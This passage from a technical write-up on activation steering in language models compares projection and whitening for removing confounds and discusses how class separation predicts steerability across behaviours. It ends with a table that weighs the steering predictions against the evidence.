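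Projection also introduces an error when the confound is not perpendicular to the concept. In the earlier truth example, the contaminated mean difference was (4, 1), with truth along (3, 0) and the nuisance feature along (1, 1). Deleting the component along (1, 1) leaves (1.5, −1.5), which equals one step of truth minus 1.5 units of the nuisance feature. This is slightly worse than whitening, which overcorrected by 1.2 units.

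### Separation as a predictor of steering

Braun tested whether the geometry of the training activations predicts which behaviours respond to steering. For 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two class means and computed the separation d′. Behaviours with greater separation tended to have larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering backfired. The result also held when Braun measured separation along the LDA direction and a logistic probe's direction.

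This finding is compatible with the results of Sadeghi and Becker because Braun compared different behaviours, always steering along the mean difference. It suggests that behaviours with well-separated classes are easier to steer, but not that the direction of greatest separation steers best for a given behaviour.

The length of the vector may account for part of the correlation. Braun added the mean difference without normalising it, scaled by the same set of factors for every behaviour. The more steerable behaviours had larger differences between paired activations, and those differences also agreed more closely in direction, as described earlier. Both properties make the mean difference longer, so these behaviours received a longer steering vector at each factor.

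Braun also measured separation on the training activations, so separation along the LDA direction is informative only if the estimator uses enough shrinkage or it is measured on held-out data. A direction with low separation can still steer, since the mean difference steered truthfulness in Gemma with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

The table breaks the steering prediction into its parts and adds the new evidence on probes.

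| Prediction | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| With plenty of data, full whitening still steers worse than the mean difference | LDA scores 23.6 against 84.5 in Llama and 11.1 against 83.1 in Aya, with 100,000 tokens per language | Supported, though only for language control and without a fixed side effect |
| If whitening helps steering, it helps most in small samples | Intermediate directions gain 27% to 56% for sentiment, but matched texts remove most of the gain; Sadeghi and Becker did not vary N | Untested |
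| Whitening can keep an advantage when the mean difference carries a confound | Projection cuts the loss from a planted topic from 46% to 12%; LDA gains 1.4 to 5.0 points on reasoning and coding | Supported for projection; uncertain for whitening, because LDA also set the strength of the push |
| Shrunken whitening helps a probe even when N is below d | AUROC rises from 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference to 0.96–0.98 near λ = τ | Well supported for truthfulness and sentiment in three models |
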